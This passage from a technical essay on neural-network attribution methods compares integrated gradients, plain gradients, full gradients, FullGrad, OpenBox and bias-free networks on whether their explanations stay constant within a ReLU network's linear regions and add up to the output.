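| Plain gradient | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | Yes |
| IG from (0, 0) | (2.0, 2.4) | (4, 2) | No, and the order reverses |
| Recalibrated IG from (0, 0) | (1.58, 2.65) | (3.0, 2.5) | No, and the order reverses |
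| Step of 0.1 down the gradient | (0.28, 0.03) | (0.28, 0.03) | Yes |
| Step of 0.25 down the gradient | (0.54, 0.14) | (0.71, 0.08) | No, but the order stays the same |
| Reference with the same output, displacement (−0.3, 0.9) | (−0.9, 0.9) | (−0.9, 0.9) | Yes |

The scores in the last row agree perfectly but rank the less influential feature first at both inputs, so consistency alone is not enough. A blank map would also pass the test. The test therefore needs a second measurement, such as how closely each map's ranking follows the sizes of the region's weights.

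Methods that use random references need another control. LPI, for example, can give different maps for the same input x because it draws different references each time. Running it repeatedly on x would show how much the maps vary from sampling alone, and only differences larger than that would be evidence of inconsistency.

The size of the regions also affects how to interpret the results. In a large image classifier, x and y might differ by only 0.15 grey levels, while IG's path from a black image is about 130 grey levels long. Moving from x to y would change IG's displacement by around 0.1%, so its two maps would probably look almost the same even though they violate weak dependence. UNI's displacement is about as small as the difference between the inputs, so its maps could change much more. The test would be more informative on small networks and tabular models, where regions can be large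 enough for a user to notice a reversal.

It would also help to compare each pair with another pair the same distance apart but on opposite sides of a region boundary. If a method's maps change as much within regions as across boundaries, its choice of reference does not track the regions.

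## Which explanations stay constant in a region without a nearby reference?

Finding a useful reference in the input's linear region is hard, but the region's linear function is easy to obtain. In a ReLU network, one gradient calculation at the input gives the weights w, and the constant is b = f(x) − w·x.

Several kinds of explanation rely on this. They differ mainly in how they treat the constant term. The plain gradient ignores it, full gradients divide it among the network's biases, OpenBox reports it along with the region's borders, and bias-free networks don't have one.

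### The gradient alone

The gradient equals w, so it is constant in a region. It also leaves out much of the model. Srinivas and Fleuret consider the small network w₁·ReLU(w₀x + b₀) + b₁. Its gradient is w₁w₀ when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. Changing b₁ does not affect the gradient, and neither does a small change to b₀. A common sanity check replaces trained parameters with random ones and requires the map to change, but a gradient map would stay the same if only b₁ were replaced.

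The constant can determine which class a model predicts. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023), which describes networks designed to be easy to explain, reports that in some versions the bias term made up most of the difference between the two most likely classes. A gradient map for such a model leaves out the main reason one class scored higher than the other.

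Saturation is the extreme case, because the gradient is zero whatever the output of the flat region.

### Full gradients

Srinivas and Fleuret keep the gradient and add one number for each bias. They start from the scaling rule for ReLU networks without biases, f(kx) = k·f(x) for positive k. Differentiating both sides with respect to k at k = 1 gives ∇f(x)·x = f(x).

In a network with biases, the same argument works if the biases are multiplied by k too. Differentiating then gives

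f(x) = ∇f(x)·x + Σⱼ bⱼ × ∂f/∂bⱼ.

The running function has a single bias, the −0.5 inside the ReLU. Where the unit is on, a small increase in this bias raises the output by twice as much, so the bias term is −0.5 × 2 = −1. Where the unit is off, the term is 0.

| Input | Gradient | Gradient · input | Bias term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (3, 1) | 7 | −1 | 6 |
| (1.5, 0.9) | (3, 1) | 5.4 | −1 | 4.4 |
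| (1, 1) | (1, 3) | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The bias terms stay constant for the same reason as the gradient. The derivative ∂f/∂bⱼ adds up the products of weights along every route from unit j to the output through units that are on, so it can change only when a unit switches on or off.

This constancy holds only for inputs with the same on/off pattern, not throughout every linear region, as Srinivas and Fleuret claim. The network ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x) computes x − 1 everywhere, so it has just one linear region. Its two hidden biases are −1 and 1. Their terms are (−1, 0) above x = 1 and (0, −1) below it. The total is always b = −1, but the division between the units changes, so strictly only the total satisfies weak dependence. This should rarely matter in practice, because regions and patterns nearly coincide for typical weights.

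Proposition 1 does not apply to full gradients because they contain more than one score per feature. With D features and F biases, they contain D + F numbers, although the weights and one additional number would be enough to recover the output.

They achieve completeness only in the broad sense. In the running function's upper region, the list is (3, 1, −1), which sums to 3 at every input even though the output varies. Multiplying the weights by the input gives (6, 1, −1) at (2, 1) and (4.5, 0.9, −1) at (1.5, 0.9). These lists sum to the outputs, 6 and 4.4, but they change with the input.

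In the saturation example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the explanation attributes the entire output to the outer constant. A user who wants to know which feature raised the output from 0 to 1 learns only that the output is constant near x = 2.

### From full gradients to a picture

Image networks can have millions of units, so nobody can read the full list. A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position in the image, so each filter's bias terms form a small map of the image. Srinivas and Fleuret combine these maps into a single picture, FullGrad. They take absolute values, rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, enlarge it to image size, and add all the maps to a similar one for gradient times input.

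The FullGrad saliency map again has one score per pixel, so the impossibility result applies to it. Srinivas and Fleuret concede this and call the map approximate. Taking absolute values and rescaling means the scores no longer add up to the network's output, and multiplying the gradient by the input makes them vary within a region. The map also leaves out the biases of fully connected layers, which have no position in the image.

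Sarpong and Commey write that FullGrad "satisfies completeness exactly", but this is true only of the decomposition, not of the picture. Their printed formula doesn't satisfy completeness either, because it adds the whole bias total to every feature's score. For the running function at (2, 1), it gives (5, 0), which sums to 5 instead of 6.

FullGrad did well in its inventors' main tests in 2019. Blackening the pixels it scored lowest in ImageNet photographs changed a VGG-16 network's output less than blackening those scored lowest by IG, plain gradients or two other methods. The inventors also removed the highest-scoring pixels from the small photographs of CIFAR-100 and retrained a classifier. Its accuracy fell most when FullGrad had scored the pixels.

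Results on MNIST digits were mixed. IG was best at finding unimportant pixels. At the highest of three removal levels, removing them changed the output by 44% with IG and 55% with FullGrad. The test replaced pixels with black, which favours IG if its reference is also black. Another test removed pixels to turn an 8 into a 3, which requires signed scores. FullGrad scored 8.3, compared with 11.9 for the plain gradient and 12.9 for a version of FullGrad without absolute values, but the standard deviations were around 20.

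In an independent study, *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, Grabska-Barwińska (2020) examined why FullGrad works by replacing each layer's bias terms with the activity of its units times their gradients. In VGG-16, these activity maps identified important areas better than the bias maps in every layer, and combining those from just the top three layers outperformed FullGrad. Her version of FullGrad merged the bias maps layer by layer, so it was not an exact copy. She concluded that FullGrad benefits from combining layers and that the exact decomposition contributes little.

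She also showed that a network has many exact decompositions. For any layer, one can multiply its activities by their gradients and add the bias terms from the layers above. Each decomposition sums to the output, so completeness doesn't determine which one to show.

### Reporting the function and its region

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, report the linear function and the region in which it applies. Their method, OpenBox, has three steps:

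1. Run the input through the network and record which units are on.
2. Multiply the layers' weight matrices together, with zeros in place of the units that are off. This gives w for each class's logit, and a similar calculation with the biases gives b.
3. Write down the linear inequality that keeps each hidden unit in its current state. Together the inequalities enclose the region, and any that the others already imply can go.

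For the running function, OpenBox gives the same explanation at (2, 1) and (1.5, 0.9), with weights (3, 1) and constant −1. This explanation is valid wherever x1 − x2 > 0.5. The weights are the gradient, so OpenBox adds the constant and the inequality. The inequality shows how far the explanation extends, which no attribution map does.

Chu and colleagues tested the method on very small networks. The largest had two inputs and 22 hidden units. Two others had ten hidden units each and classified small greyscale images from Fashion-MNIST, one separating ankle boots from bags and the other coats from pullovers. Ten units allow 1,024 patterns, but only 78 and 23 of them occurred among the 8,000 training images in each task.

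One experiment compared OpenBox with LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. OpenBox matched the network's predictions exactly on 600 test images from each task, which was almost guaranteed because it evaluates the same function as the network. LIME's predictions for coats and pullovers were often far off.

Comparing explanations for similar images is more informative. Chu and colleagues paired each image with its nearest neighbour. In about half the pairs, OpenBox gave both images identical weights because they were in the same region. LIME's explanations were less alike. In the other half, the neighbour could lie across a border, where OpenBox has no guarantees.

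The usefulness of this consistency depends on the size of the regions. When Chu and colleagues trained the coat and pullover network with non-negative, mostly zero weights, one region contained over 98% of the training images, so a single linear classifier explains almost every prediction. In ResNet-50, the linear prediction typically fails within a fraction of a grey level, so two different photographs would almost never share an explanation.

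The inequalities also become unmanageable in large networks. Each has one coefficient per input value, so describing a single region of a network with a million units and 150,528 input values would take about 150 billion coefficients. A user could still check whether two inputs share a pattern by running both through the network.

OpenBox needs access to the network's weights. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs* (2019) removes that requirement with OpenAPI, which recovers the linear function from outputs alone. A linear function of d features has d + 1 unknowns, its weights and its constant. OpenAPI evaluates the model at d + 2 points close together, so that the extra equation serves as a check. If the points straddle a border, the equations almost certainly contradict one another, and the method tries again with points closer to the input.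 For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, each attempt would take 150,530 evaluations.

### Networks without biases

The constant disappears if the network has no biases. *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (Mohan, Kadkhodaie and colleagues, 2019) proves the scaling rule for such networks. Multiplying the input by a positive number changes the size of the sum entering each unit but not its sign, so no unit switches on or off.

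Every linear region is therefore a cone, which contains the whole ray from zero through any of its points. IG from an all-zero reference follows that ray. Since the gradient is the same all the way along, the average gradient is the gradient at the input, and feature i scores

IGᵢ(x) = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ(x).

The scores sum to f(x) because f(0) = 0. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) proves this formula and extends it to functions that satisfy f(αx) = αᵏ·f(x) by dividing the scores by k. For x1·x2 at (1, 1), k is 2 and one gradient gives the IG scores, (1/2, 1/2).

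Removing the −0.5 from the running function shows what this achieves:

| Model | Input | Average gradient from (0, 0) | IG scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the bias | (1.5, 0.9) | (1.33, 2.67) | (2.0, 2.4) |
| With the bias | (2, 1) | (2, 2) | (4, 2) |
| Without the bias | (1.5, 0.9) | (3, 1) | (4.5, 0.9) |
| Without the bias | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | (6, 1) |
| Without the bias | (4, 2) | (3, 1) | (12, 2) |

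Without the bias, the average gradient is the same at every input in the region, but the scores still vary with the displacement and double when the input doubles.

Hesse and colleagues consider this scaling desirable and propose as an axiom that multiplying the input and the reference by α should multiply the scores by α. This axiom conflicts with weak dependence. In a bias-free network, x and 2x lie in the same region, so weak dependence requires their maps to be equal, while the axiom requires the map for 2x to be twice the map for x. Both conditions can hold only if every score is zero.

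A user who wants a constant explanation can report the gradient alone. In a bias-free network, the gradient is also complete in the broad sense, which is one of the two exceptions to Proposition 1.

Bias-free networks also avoid the usual problem with saturation. In a flat region w is zero, so the output is also zero, the same as at the reference, and there is no change in output for the attributions to miss. However, these networks can't compute a function such as 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

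These benefits require a zero reference. The line from (0, 1) to (2, 1) crosses the crease of the bias-free function halfway, so IG averages two gradients. Even with a zero reference, zero-valued features score zero, and shifting the data's encoding would normally bring the biases back.

### What removing the biases costs

Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers, with and without biases, on ImageNet. The table shows how often the right class was among the network's top five predictions, and the average relative difference between IG from zero and gradient times input.

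| Network | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without | IG difference with biases | IG difference without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG-16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Accuracy drops slightly, though ResNet-50 makes about a fifth more errors. The differences in the last two columns confirm the formula, and the small remainders come from approximating the integral. The large values for ordinary networks need some caution because the measure divides by each pixel's IG score, and scores close to zero can inflate it.

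Bias-free networks also have practical advantages. Lowering image contrast sharply reduced the accuracy of the ordinary AlexNet but not that of the bias-free version. Computing IG for a bias-free network takes one gradient instead of the 128 that Hesse and colleagues needed for an accurate approximation, so it is fast enough to use during training.

Later work found a somewhat larger drop in accuracy. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024), a standard ResNet-50 put the right class first for 76.1% of ImageNet images. This fell to 75.8% without batch normalisation, a kind of layer that rescales and shifts the units' values, and to 73.5% when the biases were removed as well. To test explanations, Hesse and colleagues hid one patch of an image at a time and compared the drop in the logit with the sum of the patch's scores. Removing batch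 normalisation improved the match for every method they examined, and removing the biases improved it further for almost all. This test measures the effect of removing a patch, so it is evidence about what each patch contributes, not about whether an explanation stays constant.

Grabska-Barwińska removed the biases from pretrained networks. Setting them to zero in one step ruined the performance of the networks that used batch normalisation, which contains large hidden constants. Five of the six networks without it lost less than 1% accuracy. By shrinking the biases gradually while retraining, she recovered the full performance of VGG-16 and more than 99% of ResNet-50's. The signed maps for ResNet-50 became more accurate, but the best saliency maps did not improve, and she concluded that completeness is not essential for interpretability.

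A network without explicit biases may still learn to produce constants. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* reports that some such models learned to compute biases from the edges of the image. An explanation would then presumably attribute the effect of a constant to pixels at the image's edges.

Making a network bias-free can even help it remove noise from photographs. Mohan and colleagues trained denoising networks on weak noise, with a standard deviation of up to 10 grey levels. At 90 grey levels, the ordinary network performed poorly, while the bias-free one performed about as well as the best methods of the time. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (Markou, 2026) describes a bias-free network with 0.82 million parameters that matched or beat two older networks of similar size. It came within about 0.3 to 1.7 decibels of models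 with 15 to 39 times as many parameters.

Markou also warns that the scaling property is fragile. In the finished network, scaling the input scaled the output almost exactly, with relative errors below 0.0001. Adding a single LayerNorm, a normalisation layer common in transformers, raised the error to about 0.9. It is therefore worth checking whether a trained network has the property by scaling a few inputs.

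### Transformers

Transformers have no linear regions, and even the full-gradient formula fails for most of them. In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) trace the failure to operations that multiply or divide quantities that all depend on the input. For x², the gradient times the input is 2x·x, twice the output. For a LayerNorm, this product is close to zero because scaling the input leaves the output almost unchanged.

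The remedy changes only the gradient calculation. It treats attention weights, LayerNorm's denominators and similar factors as constants, so x² becomes a fixed number times x. At x = 3, the altered gradient is 3, and multiplying it by the input gives the correct output, 9. In a deletion test on a vision transformer, the change raised the average score of FullGrad+, an extension of FullGrad, from 48.1 to 62.8 across four datasets. IG scored 36.6 and random maps scored 26.9.

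*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) applies the same idea to language models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 3. The altered gradient times the input reproduced the model's output with a relative error of about one in a million, but only at the input where Golden computed the gradient. So "locally linear" in the title doesn't mean that nearby inputs share the same weights. These methods restore completeness at a single input, but they don't keep the explanation constant across a region. The altered gradient also no longer measures the function's slope. For x² at 3, it is 3, while the true slope is 6.

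### What each option keeps

| Explanation | Constant in a region | Completeness | One score per feature | Model unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | No | Ordinary | Yes | Yes |
| Plain gradient | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full gradients | Yes, for one on/off pattern | Broad | No, one more per bias | Yes |
| FullGrad picture | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenBox | Yes | Broad | No, a constant and inequalities as well | Yes |
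| Gradient of a bias-free network | Yes | Broad | Yes | No |
| IG from zero in a bias-free network | No | Ordinary | Yes | No |

No explanation in the table combines constancy with ordinary completeness, so a user who wants constancy has to settle for the broad sense.

If nobody wants to retrain a ReLU network, reporting the gradient and the total constant b gives constancy and broad completeness with the least computation. It takes one gradient calculation and adds one number to the map. The additional numbers in full gradients are useful only if the user wants to know which units the constant comes from, and OpenBox's inequalities are useful only if the user wants to know where the explanation stops applying.
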